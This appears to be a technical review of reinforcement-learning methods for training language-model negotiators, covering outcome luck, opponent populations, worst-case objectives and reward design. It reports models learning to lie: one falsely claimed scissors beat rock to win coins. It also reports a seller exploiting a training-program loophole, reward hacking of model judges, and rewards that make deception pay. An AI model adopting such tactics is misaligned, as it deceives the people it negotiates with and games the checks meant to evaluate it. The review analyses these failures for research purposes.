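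Training with an accommodating partner can also teach a model to be dishonest. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which ran with little reasoning. In their game, Trust-and-Split, two players with rock, paper or scissors hands divide coins, and each coin is worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. The trained model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and so it should get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The claim would not have worked on a partner that checked it.

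In self-play, partners can adapt to each other's habits. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained several pairs of agents separately in laser tag, then swapped partners between pairs. The average reward fell by between 34% and 72%, with the largest loss on the largest map, although every pair had trained under the same conditions.

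Self-play can make partners generous or greedy, depending on the reward. When Piche and colleagues rewarded both players in Trust-and-Split for their combined result, each earned 49.9 points a round with its training partner. Against agents trained for their own gain, these players earned 17.5 points while their opponents earned 50.6. Self-play with separate rewards made every model tested greedy.

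### One trained model against different opponents

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, show how much a score can depend on the opponent. Their game is a repeated form of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a point by choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise, over 50 rounds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on recorded games against six simple programs. One program, win-stay/lose-shift, repeats a choice that worked and changes one that failed, so it is easy to predict. After 600 updates, the average scores per match were:

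| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay/lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| A program that models how its opponent learns | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, not used in training | −8.6 | −17.5 |

Between 100 and 600 updates, the hider's average score over the six training opponents rose from 4.3 to 7.2, and win-stay/lose-shift accounted for nearly half of the gain. Over the same period, the hider's score against GPT-5.4 fell from −7.3 to −17.5. The seeker improved against the training opponents and also against GPT-5.4, where its score rose from −14.1 to −8.6, so doing better against weak opponents doesn't always mean doing worse against strong ones.

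The experiment doesn't show that easy opponents caused the losses. Xie and colleagues have no matching scores from before this training, and GPT-5.4 may simply be a better player. The reward also depended on whether the model predicted the opponent's move and chose the right reply, not on the match score. But the results show why a trainer should report scores for each opponent separately.

### Training against a population

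The simplest way to vary the opponents is to draw a different one for each episode, but they have to differ in behavior that matters. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller trained against one version of a buyer model, then faced a "diverse" pool of three versions saved at different points in the same training run. These versions may share the same weaknesses. Suh and colleagues gave their role-playing user different personalities, such as an impatient one, and the assistant trained with it beat the untrained one in 61% of comparisons on a benchmark, up from 55% with the simplest role-playing user. An assistant trained with the simulator that had learned from real users' messages still did better, at 68%.

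Lanctot and colleagues generate new opponents automatically, with a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Each player starts with a single policy that acts at random.
2. For each player, the trainer uses reinforcement learning to find a new policy that does well against a mixture of the other players' stored policies.
3. The trainer adds the new policies to the store, plays the untested combinations, and records the average results in a table.
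4. From this table, the trainer computes how often each stored policy should appear in the next mixture, and returns to step 2.

In ordinary self-play, the agent trains only against its latest policy. Training against a mixture that gives some weight to every stored policy keeps the agent from preparing for just one kind of opponent.

The cost grows quickly. Each round needs a new training run for each player, and with $K$ policies for each of $n$ players the table has $K^n$ entries. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also built a cheaper version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel and doesn't store the table. They compared it with independent training, and measured the combined reward of both players:

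| Game | Independent, own partner | Independent, new partner | Population, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 26.6 |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 23.5 |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 15.9 |
| Collecting apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 138.7 |
| Finding a path | 108.7 | 106.3 | 91.5 |

Population training helped greatly in laser tag. In the other two games, where independently trained agents already worked well with new partners, it lowered the reward by 6% and 14%.

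PSRO also doesn't reproduce the mix of opponents in a real market. In the running example, a tough buyer keeps 10 points against a careless seller and 6 against a careful one, while a generous buyer keeps 2 and 3, respectively. Buyers trained to maximize their own share would all become tough, and the seller would learn to be careful even if most real buyers were generous.

### Exploiters and worst-case objectives

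A trainer can also look for the current agent's weaknesses directly. The trainer freezes the seller, trains a buyer, called an exploiter, to do as well as possible against it, adds that buyer to the seller's training set, and repeats. Even if the trainer never adds the exploiter to the training set, it tests how much a determined opponent could gain. Each test requires another training run, and passing it shows only that this exploiter failed to find a weakness.

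In bargaining, the exploiter should be rewarded for maximizing its own share of the surplus rather than for minimizing its opponent's result. These goals are equivalent in a zero-sum game, but in bargaining, a buyer rewarded for minimizing the seller's result would refuse every deal. Every selling policy would then earn zero, and the seller would learn nothing.

A worst-case objective chooses the policy with the best result against its most damaging opponent:

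$$\max_\pi \; \min_{o \in O} \; J(\pi, o)$$

Here $J(\pi, o)$ is the average result of policy $\pi$ against opponent $o$, and $O$ is the set of opponents the trainer considers possible. In the worst case, careless play earns 0 and careful play earns 4, so the seller plays carefully whatever share of buyers is generous. As with exploiters, $O$ must exclude buyers who refuse every deal.

Risk-sensitive objectives are less extreme. One of them, conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of results. Suppose 10% of the training buyers are tough. If the seller maximizes the average of its worst 20% of sales, half of those sales are to tough buyers. Careless play then averages 4 and careful play averages 5.5, as in the half-and-half market. With this training mix, careful play has the higher average whenever $\alpha$ is below one half.

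This works without labels for the buyers, but it needs some tough buyers in the training set. It also selects episodes by their results, which reintroduces outcome luck. If the surplus varied, for example, many of the worst sales would be those with little surplus to divide, and the seller would learn mostly from them. The estimates are also noisier because only a fraction of the episodes count.

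### What caution costs

The main objection to worst-case training is that it gives up gains with cooperative partners. In a market where 90% of buyers really are generous, the careful seller earns half a point less per sale than the careless one.

Poker provides some evidence of this trade-off. Xia and colleagues also tested a program based on counterfactual regret minimization, a method for approximating equilibrium play. It was the hardest agent to exploit but won only 1.2 big blinds per 100 hands against a mixed field. Their own agent was easier to exploit but won 15.8, though its lead may again be partly luck. In a small version of poker, Lanctot and colleagues found that a competing method eventually became harder to exploit than theirs, but theirs won more against fixed opponents. They suggest that their agents had learned to recognize and exploit an opponent's weaknesses during play.

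The seller loses at most 1 point a sale by being careful unnecessarily, but can lose 4 by being careless when care is needed. Care is therefore the better choice unless the trainer has good evidence that more than 80% of buyers are generous. A trainer who knows nothing about the market could also have the seller disclose in one sale out of five, which limits the average loss relative to the better policy to 0.8 points a sale, whatever the mix of buyers.

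A seller that could recognize the buyer's type would not have to choose between the two. It would earn 8 from generous buyers and 4 from tough ones, or 6 on average in the half-and-half market. In a single sale, the seller has to choose its first message before it can tell which type it faces, but in repeated dealings it can respond to how the buyer has behaved.

### Generosity as a response

In repeated interactions, a partner may be generous because the agent treated it well earlier. That generosity is neither luck nor a flaw in the training set, and subtracting it as luck would violate the independence condition for hindsight baselines.

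Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, build this influence into the policy gradient. They assume that the other player seeks its own highest return and more often chooses actions that it expects to pay well. The agent can then influence the other player by changing which actions pay. Their method replaces the agent's advantage at step $t$ with

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k\Big) A^2_t$$

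$A^1$ is the agent's own advantage, $A^2$ is the other player's, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The sum measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far. The extra term reinforces actions that help the other player if the interaction has gone well, and actions that hurt the other player if it has gone badly.

Suppose a concession has an advantage of −1 for the seller and +3 for the buyer, and $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5. If the sum of the seller's past advantages is +2, the adjusted advantage is $-1 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 3 = +2$, and the concession becomes more likely. If the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −4.

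Duque and colleagues tested the method on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to defect. The agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models. In a game where two players repeatedly divide items that they value differently, Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8 points a round with each other, compared with 82.5 for two agents that always demanded everything. Against an agent that always demanded everything, they still earned 82.0, nearly as much as another such agent would, while an agent that always cooperated earned only 68.3. In Trust-and-Split, an exploiter trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

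The method was not fully reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and three runs with a different model family broke down. The agents also exploited unconditional cooperators somewhat, earning 134 points to the cooperators' 103 in the item-dividing game. Keeping earlier versions of the agent as opponents helped in that game, but every run without the extra advantage term became greedy even with those opponents.

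Training also requires the other player's advantages, which a trainer can compute for a simulated buyer but usually not for a human one. The method works only if the other player can respond to the agent's behavior, so it would not help a seller who meets each buyer once, when the buyer's type is already fixed.

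## Experiments that trained language models on negotiated outcomes

Four studies from 2026 trained language models on the results of negotiations. Most of the trained models bargained better afterwards, even with opponents they had not met in training, so outcome luck does not generally prevent this kind of training from working. The exceptions were the models in one study, which lost their earlier bargaining gains, probably for reasons other than luck, and one small seller model in another, which improved against only one of its two test buyers. None of the four studies separates the effect of luck from the effect of generous opponents.

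Most negotiation agents before 2025 were smaller and more specialized. Bergemann and colleagues mention a 2017 system that learned to divide bundles of items through conversation. They also mention 2022 agents that learned from past eBay sales and outperformed people by opening more aggressively and bargaining longer.

### The four set-ups

Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to play either side in the sale of a single item. Tabacof and Joglekar trained four Gemma 4 sellers to negotiate contracts. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to act as a buyer. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* trained the same base model to act as a seller that bargains privately with three buyers but has too few messages to bargain fully with all of them.

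| Trained model | Opponent in training | Reward for a deal | No deal | Deal beyond the model's own limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B, both roles | GPT-4.1 | Share of the surplus | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 sellers, 2.3B to 31B | GPT-5.4-mini (80%), GPT-5.5 (20%) | Value of the contract, from 0 to 1 | −0.3 | No extra penalty |
| 30B buyer | An untrained copy of itself | Share of the surplus | 0 | Negative, down to −1 |
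| 30B multi-buyer seller | Three copies of a trained buyer | Share of the gap between cost and list price | 0 | −1 |

The first three studies used GRPO with groups of eight rollouts that share an item and the two sides' private prices or preferences.

Tabacof and Joglekar also assign one buyer model to each scenario, so all eight rollouts in a group use the same buyer, and they divide by the group's standard deviation. In the running example, that combination could teach the seller the wrong policy. They did not train a seller without the division, so its effect on their results is unknown.

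### When a bad deal scores the same as no deal

Bergemann and colleagues trained their models in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, and then trained against GPT-4.1 with GRPO. The researchers tested the models in 19,200 negotiations against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which was not used in training. In half of these negotiations, the seller's lowest acceptable price was above the buyer's highest, so the right result was no deal.

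The table covers tests against GPT-4.1 in which a beneficial deal was possible. Each cell gives the figures for the model before training, after imitation, and after reinforcement learning, in that order. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Model | Deals closed | Share of surplus per deal | Share averaged over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B seller | 80% → 70% → 78% | 33% → 61% → 32% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
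| 8B buyer | 70% → 86% → 70% | 22% → 41% → 20% | 16% → 35% → 14% |
| 14B seller | 97% → 49% → 99% | 39% → 58% → 40% | 38% → 29% → 40% |
| 14B buyer | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 45% → 22% | 23% → 32% → 21% |

(The paper's text puts the untrained 8B buyer's deal rate at 53.5%, but the improvement it quotes matches the 70% in its own table.)

Imitation raised every model's share of the surplus, but all except the 8B buyer closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning restored the deal rates but eliminated the gains in share.

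The 8B seller also became worse at refusing impossible deals. At each stage of training, it was tested against o3-mini in 400 negotiations where no price suited both sides. It made a deal in 16 of them (4.0%) before imitation training, 1 (0.25%) after it, and 26 (6.5%) after reinforcement learning. The rise from 1 to 26 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 16 and 26 could be.

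Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, because walking away and accepting a price that loses money both earn zero utility reward. Suppose the seller in the running example, who needs at least 50, meets a buyer who can pay only 45. Selling at 45 would leave the seller 5 points worse off than walking away, but if some of the eight rollouts accept 45 and others refuse, all eight get a utility reward of 0. Closing does earn utility reward whenever a good deal exists, so the model can learn to close even in negotiations where closing does harm.

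This is a flaw in the reward, not an effect of luck. The two actions earn the same average reward although one is worse, and more episodes, better estimates or different buyers would not change that. Only a different reward, such as one that penalizes selling below the limit, can distinguish them.

The rest of the reward gave up to 1.5 points for valid messages and consistent offers. In an impossible negotiation, only these points can differ between rollouts, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. If seven rollouts earn 1.50 points and the eighth earns 1.45 because of a faulty message, the eighth gets an advantage of about −2.6, even if it was the only one to refuse a bad price.

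The 14B seller trained with the same flawed reward but made impossible deals in at most 0.25% of tests at every stage. Bergemann and colleagues point out that two models are too few to tell whether size made the difference.

Their explanation accounts less well for the lost surplus. The last column of the table gives the average utility reward in cases where a beneficial deal exists, so a model that learned to close more deals at worse prices should have raised that average, as the 14B seller did, from 29% to 40%. The average fell by 11 to 21 points in the other three rows, so those models earned less of the reward that training was supposed to maximize.

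Reinforcement learning also changed the models' results very little. Across both test opponents, 14 of the 16 deal rates and surplus shares were within about two points of the untrained model's. The paper's appendix describes an early phase of reinforcement learning in which the model learned to write valid commands, and a later one in which violations of price limits fell from over 30% to under 5%. This is puzzling because the models had already learned the commands in the imitation stage and, right after it, broke their price limits in about 1% of tests or fewer.

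According to the paper, reinforcement learning started from the imitation-trained models, but all this would be easier to explain if it had started from the untrained ones. I therefore don't consider this study good evidence that outcome rewards erode bargaining skill.

### How behavior changed during training

The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained for 60 updates, each using 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 products. Over the first 12 updates, its opening offers fell so low that the seller kept walking away. Between updates 12 and 20, the deal rate reached its lowest point and the average reward stalled, because a few very cheap purchases offset many failures. Over the next ten updates, the buyer raised its opening offers and closed more deals. It then lowered them again while still reaching a deal in about 90% of negotiations.

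An extremely low offer is a gamble on how the seller will react, and the occasional bargain is partly luck. Training did not make such offers a lasting habit. Each failed negotiation earned 0, and each update used hundreds of negotiations, so the failures counted against the lowest offers. If the trainer had kept only the cheapest purchases for the model to imitate, the failures would have had no effect, as with the seller that keeps only its sales at 58. This was a single training run, but the result is what we would expect if luck averages out.

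The paper attributes the last phase to "sophisticated" persuasion, but doesn't test the simpler explanation that the buyer had learned how low this particular seller would go. In the paper's sample transcript, the trained buyer offers $10 for a cologne listed at $70. The seller, whose cost is $23.24, replies that it can't go below $30, and eventually accepts $30. The buyer's messages are short and ordinary.

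The same seller was tougher on disclosure, in the terms of the running example. The untrained buyer offered $56 for the cologne and called it "my max budget", and the seller accepted, which left the buyer with none of the surplus.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* introduces luck by randomly assigning budgets to three buyers. One buyer's budget is 40–55% of the list price, another's is 65–80%, and the third's is 100–115%. Every buyer must open at 25–30% of the list price, so the opening offers don't reveal who can pay most. The buyers are copies of a model that learned to bargain in the previous study.

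The seller's behavior changed in three phases over 72 updates:

- In the first 12 updates it learned not to sell below cost. The share of episodes that ended with this error fell from about 25% to 0.5%.
- Up to update 30 it learned to close, and its deal rate rose from about 46% to 62%. It contacted fewer buyers and sold at prices near cost to whichever buyer was closest to agreeing.
- After that it learned to look for the richest buyer. The share of its deals that went to that buyer rose from about 56% to 97%, and its share of the gap between cost and list price reached about 68%.

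Early in training, the seller met the richest buyer largely by chance. Later, it controlled this outcome by using its first messages to find out which buyer would pay more. Subtracting the chosen buyer's budget from the reward as luck would have removed the credit for this skill, since the budget depended on which buyer the seller chose.

The design also makes luck matter less than it would in a real market. Every episode contains one buyer from each budget range, so the seller never meets three poor buyers or three rich ones. The experiment's success does not show how well the same training would work if budgets varied freely.

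### Results against unfamiliar opponents

The 30B buyer's gains carried over to a new seller model and to hostile sellers. The hostile ones were the training seller's model with added instructions to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer. The table gives average rewards:

| Seller | Trained buyer | Untrained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.766 | 0.013 | 0.402 |
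| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | −0.274 | 0.182 |
| Begging | 0.695 | −0.017 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | −0.158 | 0.126 or 0.227 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.369 | −0.001 or 0.026 |

The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for GPT-5.4 against the last two sellers, but the trained buyer is ahead of GPT-5.4 on either set. The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half when it moved from the familiar seller to the GPT-5.4 seller. GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by slightly more than half, so the new seller was harder to bargain with, and the drop alone is not a sign of overfitting. However, the trained buyer closed only 75% of deals with the GPT-5.4 seller, down from 92% with the familiar one.

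The multi-buyer paper likewise reports that its seller kept its advantage with unseen buyer styles and budget distributions.

Tabacof and Joglekar tested each version of their sellers in 1,152 negotiations, half with Claude Sonnet 5 and half with GPT-5.6-Terra. Every seller faced the same scenarios, which removes much of the luck from the comparisons. Scores run from −0.3 to 1:

| Seller | Score before training | Gain at the shared learning rate | Gain at three times that rate |
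|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12B | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31B | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

At the shared rate, which set the same size of update for all four models, only the 2.3B seller failed to gain. It did improve with larger updates and about half as many of them, so its earlier failure doesn't show that bargaining results are too noisy for a small model to learn from. Training at the shared rate seems to have hardly changed it, while the larger models moved further from their starting points under the same settings.

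At the shared rate, the 12B and 31B sellers took most of their gains from the buyer's share, and the two sides' combined value did not detectably increase. At the higher rate, the combined value rose as well. All these figures come from one training run per version, so they don't show how much the results would vary by chance if the training were repeated.

The exception was the 2.3B seller trained at ten times the shared rate. It scored 0.112 higher than the untrained seller against Terra, which belongs to the same model family as the training buyers. Against Sonnet, it scored 0.012 lower, a difference within the margin of error. When talks failed, it had typically refused to concede in all twelve of its turns. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that it had exploited the training buyers, since refusing to concede was effective with them but not with Sonnet.

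The choice of training buyers can't be the whole explanation, because the 2.3B seller trained at three times the shared rate trained against the same buyers. Based on the published averages, it gained about 0.03 against Terra and 0.05 against Sonnet, the unrelated buyer. The stubborn seller is the better of the two only if more than about 41% of buyers behave like Terra. The test was split evenly between Terra and Sonnet, so the stubborn seller looked slightly better.

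Very large updates might have made the seller keep a tactic that succeeded early by luck, or they might just have moved it further toward what the training buyers rewarded. One run at each learning rate isn't enough to tell which happened.

A loophole in the training program may also have contributed. During training, a seller could add terms the buyer had never offered to its acceptance, and the deal would close on those terms. The test program ignored such additions. The stubborn seller made them in 56% of its closing acceptances, compared with at most 10% for the other versions. This effect is also not luck, because the loophole made the training program consistently more generous than any real buyer.

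Bergemann and colleagues' results show no sign of overfitting to GPT-4.1. Before training, their models already took 6 to 11 points less of the surplus from o3-mini than from GPT-4.1, and after reinforcement learning this gap was smaller in all four cases. This is only weak evidence against overfitting, though, because training changed those models so little.

Every test opponent in these studies was a language model. If language models share a weakness, testing against an unfamiliar model won't expose a tactic that depends on it. Extreme opening offers are the most obvious candidate for such a tactic. The 30B buyer learned to make them, and Tabacof and Joglekar's 31B seller, at the higher learning rate, named contract terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26%. Those openings would have been worth 0.757 to the seller if the buyer had accepted them unchanged, about 0.135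 more than the final deals.

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 asked for about three times its lowest acceptable price when selling, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. It won the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals, so its high asking prices did not drive the other models away. Opening offers influence people too, and the eBay agents of 2022 did well by opening aggressively, so the tactic might work on human buyers, but none of these experiments tested that.

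### The missing experiment

None of these studies appears to test whether luck alone does lasting harm. Such a test would have to vary how unpredictable the opponents are while holding fixed what each way of bargaining earns on average. Bergemann and colleagues used a single training opponent, and Tabacof and Joglekar gave every seller the same mix of opponents. The hostile instructions made the 30B buyer's opponents tougher or ruder, but not more random.

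The running example suggests a simple design. Four groups of sellers would train against different buyers, and all would then face the real market, where half the buyers are tough:

| Training buyers | Careless play earns | Careful play earns | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 4 | Always 5.5 | 4 and 5.5 |
| Variable | 8 or 0, equally often | 7 or 4, equally often | 4 and 5.5 |
| Steady, too generous | Always 7.2 | Always 6.7 | 7.2 and 6.7 |
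| Variable, too generous | 8 nine times in ten, otherwise 0 | 7 nine times in ten, otherwise 4 | 7.2 and 6.7 |

Steady and variable buyers have the same averages, so comparing them shows the effect of luck. Comparing either kind with its generous version shows the effect of generosity. If luck only adds noise, sellers trained with the variable buyers should learn careful play more slowly than those trained with the steady ones, but just as reliably. If some of them settle on careless play and stay there, luck has done lasting harm. Sellers trained with either kind of generous buyer should end up careless however long they train.

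The researcher should run each condition with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation, because the division alone could stop the sellers with variable buyers from learning to be careful.

When language models play the buyers, raising the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) would add luck, but it could also make the buyers more generous or more confused on average. A safer method is to let the buyer model write the messages while a program sets the prices.

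To keep the averages equal, the program should also draw a variable buyer's type only after the seller has made the choice under study. If it drew the type earlier, a seller in a long negotiation could recognize the type from the buyer's early replies and adapt, which would raise what careful play can earn.

The experiment would also need many more runs than the one per version that Tabacof and Joglekar were able to do. If luck traps one run in five, a researcher who trains five sellers per condition has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none trapped. With 20 sellers, that chance falls to about 1%.

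## Changing what the reward measures

Better estimators and more varied opponents don't change what the reward measures. If a sale at a loss scores the same as walking away, or a sale won by a lie scores the same as an honest one, training on more negotiations reinforces the wrong behavior. A trainer can change the reward by penalizing bad deals, comparing decisions with a rational standard, averaging over several buyers, or grading individual messages.

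### Penalties for breaking the reservation price

Bergemann and colleagues' models earned no utility reward for walking away and none for selling at a loss. The simplest remedy is to count losses. In the running example, the seller needs at least 50. Suppose that some buyers can pay only 45, and that the trainer adds a fixed penalty of 2 points to any loss:

| Result | Losses count as zero | Losses count, plus the penalty |
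|---|---|---|
| Buyer can pay 60, sale at 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Buyer can pay 60, seller walks away | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer can pay 45, seller walks away | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer can pay 45, sale at 45 | 0 | −7 |

Both walk-aways still score 0, although only one is correct. The seller can't see the buyer's limit, and it already loses the points it could have earned when it misses a good sale. A bonus for correct walk-aways would encourage the seller to give up early whenever it was unsure.

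*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses a penalty of this kind. If the buyer proposes a price above its budget, the negotiation ends with a reward of −1. The program also stops the seller from going below its cost, so the buyer can't profit from the seller's mistakes. As a result, when the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, any purchase scores −1, however much the buyer overpays. In one test, the buyer's rate of over-budget proposals fell from 7.81% to 0.20%, though this doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the training.

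Bergemann and colleagues also recommend an explicit penalty, and suggest training a model to respect its limit before rewarding it for surplus. The constraint term in their own reward penalized only accepting a deal worse than one the model had already refused, or proposing terms worse than ones the other side had already refused, so a seller could sell at a loss without incurring this penalty.

The penalty is easy to apply because the trainer needs to know only the agent's own limit, even when the counterpart is human. It is also hard to game when price is the only term. In a contract with several terms, a seller could hold the price at 50 but include free delivery, so the penalty has to apply to the value of the whole contract.

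Tabacof and Joglekar made the opposite choice. They penalized failure to agree enough that even the worst contract earned a higher reward than no contract. That is reasonable if any deal really is better than none, as their instructions to the seller implied. In a market where some deals lose money, the same reward would teach a seller to accept those deals.

### Scoring against a rational benchmark

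Sometimes a deal closes before anyone knows whether it will make money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) study a buyer who agrees on a quantity and a payment before learning how many units customers will want. Liang and Xu value the contract by its expected profit over all levels of demand, so a lucky sales season doesn't make a bad contract look good.

In their set-up, the buyer resells at $60 a unit, and demand in the high-demand case averages 80 units, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose demand follows a bell curve and the buyer orders 80 units for $4,700. The expected revenue is about $4,561, so the contract loses $139 on average, yet it makes $100 half the time. At $4,000, the same order is profitable on average but still loses money about 9% of the time. A reward based on realized profit would therefore often be positive for the first contract and sometimes negative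 for the second.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models told to refuse loss-making contracts. In the main comparison, the weakest group of models made deals with an expected loss for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest in none. In 109 of 138 such deals, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. Liang and Xu recommend checking profits automatically before a weaker model can commit to a contract. They trained no models, but a trainer could use the same calculation to penalize loss-making deals.

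A fuller benchmark compares the agent with an ideal negotiator. Liang and Xu use a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's offers. To compute it, they need the retail price, the production cost, the possible levels of demand and their probabilities, and how much each side loses by waiting. The published solution covered only negotiations the seller opens, so they derived another for those the buyer opens. The calculation would be far harder for a contract with ten terms and free conversation.

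The models captured 95.4% of the available surplus, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 at equilibrium. After subtracting losses from delay, they kept 66.2%, compared with 96.4% at equilibrium.

In the running example, if the trainer assumed that half the buyers were generous, the benchmark would score disclosure at 4 and probing at 5.5, whichever buyer the seller met. This removes the luck, but the scores now depend on how well the trainer knows the market. If the trainer wrongly assumed that 90% of buyers were generous, disclosure would score higher than probing and the seller would learn to disclose.

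An equilibrium also assumes a rational opponent. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the equilibrium gave the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but language-model buyers got 40%. A reward for staying close to the equilibrium would have penalized those buyers for doing better. An agent could game such a reward by making the equilibrium offers while lying in its messages, because the equilibrium covers only quantities and payments.

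### Averaging over several buyers

A trainer with simulated buyers can estimate the value of a decision directly. As in the C3 method, it continues the conversation several times from a saved message and averages the results, but it samples a new buyer each time. Unlike a duplicate match, which compares two players on the same deal of the cards, this method scores one decision across many buyers.

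In the running example with half the buyers generous, the table gives the chance that careless play scores higher than careful play in a single comparison:

| Buyers per decision | Separate buyers for each policy | Same buyers for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 23% | 6% |
| 16 | 8% | 1% |

Replay helps here by making each reward more reliable, which matters for methods that discard the size of the differences between rewards. GRPO can discard it when it divides by the standard deviation. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) trains negotiators with a ranking, which can also discard it. Replay doesn't reduce the number of negotiations needed. With a value baseline, trying one decision on 16 buyers reduces the noise in the average update exactly as much as 16 ordinary sales do.

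For example, when 60% of buyers were generous and each group of rollouts met only one type of buyer, the seller learned to disclose under GRPO's division. Suppose instead that every reward in a group is an average over the same four buyers. Disclosing then earns the higher reward only if all four are generous, which happens 13% of the time. If half the rollouts disclose, the average score for disclosing falls from +0.2 to −0.74, and the seller learns to probe.

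This method requires four or sixteen negotiations for each decision. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes training a voice assistant in a related way, by comparing several continuations from the same saved point in a conversation.

Averaging doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of buyers, and a seller can game the reward by exploiting a weakness that all the simulated buyers share.

### Grading conduct turn by turn

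A process reward scores individual turns, using either fixed rules or a model that acts as a judge, and it can correct for generous opponents. Suppose a trainer deducts 1 point whenever the seller reveals its limit in the first message. When 90% of the training buyers are generous, this lowers the reward for careless play from 7.2 points to 6.2, below the 6.7 for careful play, so the seller learns to probe.

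The rule works only because the trainer already knows that disclosure is a mistake in the market the seller will enter. If 90% of buyers there are actually generous, the seller makes half a point less per sale under the rule. The seller could also avoid the penalty by writing that it "can't go much below 51", which reveals almost as much.

The main argument for process rewards is that final results provide too little guidance in long tasks. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) notes that very few attempts earn a positive outcome reward, and adds rule-based rewards for correct individual steps. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that frequent turn-level rewards sped up training, but that performance and stability depended heavily on the learning algorithm. *RSPO* (2026) describes training on outcomes alone as slow, but warns that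 process rewards can conflict with the outcome they should help to achieve. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) adds that process rewards take more work to design, need more computation and are vulnerable to gaming.

Some methods derive turn-level signals from outcomes instead of written rules. *PEARL* (2026) looks for points where one continuation succeeded and another failed, collects the patterns that recur in failures, and checks them against successful behavior before using them to adjust rewards. In a negotiation, two continuations can end differently because of luck with the buyer, so comparing a single pair could label a good message as bad. Using only recurring patterns should reduce this error, though *PEARL* covers digital and household tasks, not bargaining.

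It is also unclear how much the agents' conduct improves. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that evaluations still focus on whether the agent completed the task. A higher success rate doesn't show that the individual decisions got better.

Tabacof and Joglekar object that turn-level rewards build in the designer's strategy, and Bergemann and colleagues' tournament gives this objection some support. The most successful seller, o3, opened very high and then conceded faster than any other seller. A designer might reasonably have rewarded sellers for conceding slowly, which would have discouraged part of the best strategy observed in the tournament.

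Bergemann and colleagues' rule against accepting a worse offer than one already refused is sensible, but it can have exceptions. If the seller refuses 54 and the buyer then lowers the offer to 53 and won't go higher, the seller should still take 53.

Judges make mistakes too. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, used GPT-5.1 to identify lies. In a validation test, human reviewers rejected 9.3% of the lies it had flagged. When GPT-5.4-mini was the judge instead, the estimated share of lies that customers caught changed by an average of 27 percentage points. Such errors make evaluation results less reliable, and a model trained with the judge can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly approves.

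This risk also applies when a judge scores only the result. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains models on a judge's score from 0 to 5 for the final text, with 0 if the two sides fail to agree. Checking facts is safer where possible. In *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime*, for instance, the scorer never rewards the assistant for claiming that it has completed an action before it has done so.

### Lies and skipped checks

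An outcome reward can reinforce a lie when the counterpart fails to notice it. Suppose the careful seller falsely claims to have a better offer. If the buyer believes the claim, the price rises by 3 points. If the buyer catches the lie, the talks end and the seller gets zero points. When a share $d$ of buyers catch it, the lying seller averages $8.5(1-d)$ points and the honest one 5.5, so lying earns more reward on average if $d$ is below about 35%. In that case, a better advantage estimate would only make the seller learn to lie faster.

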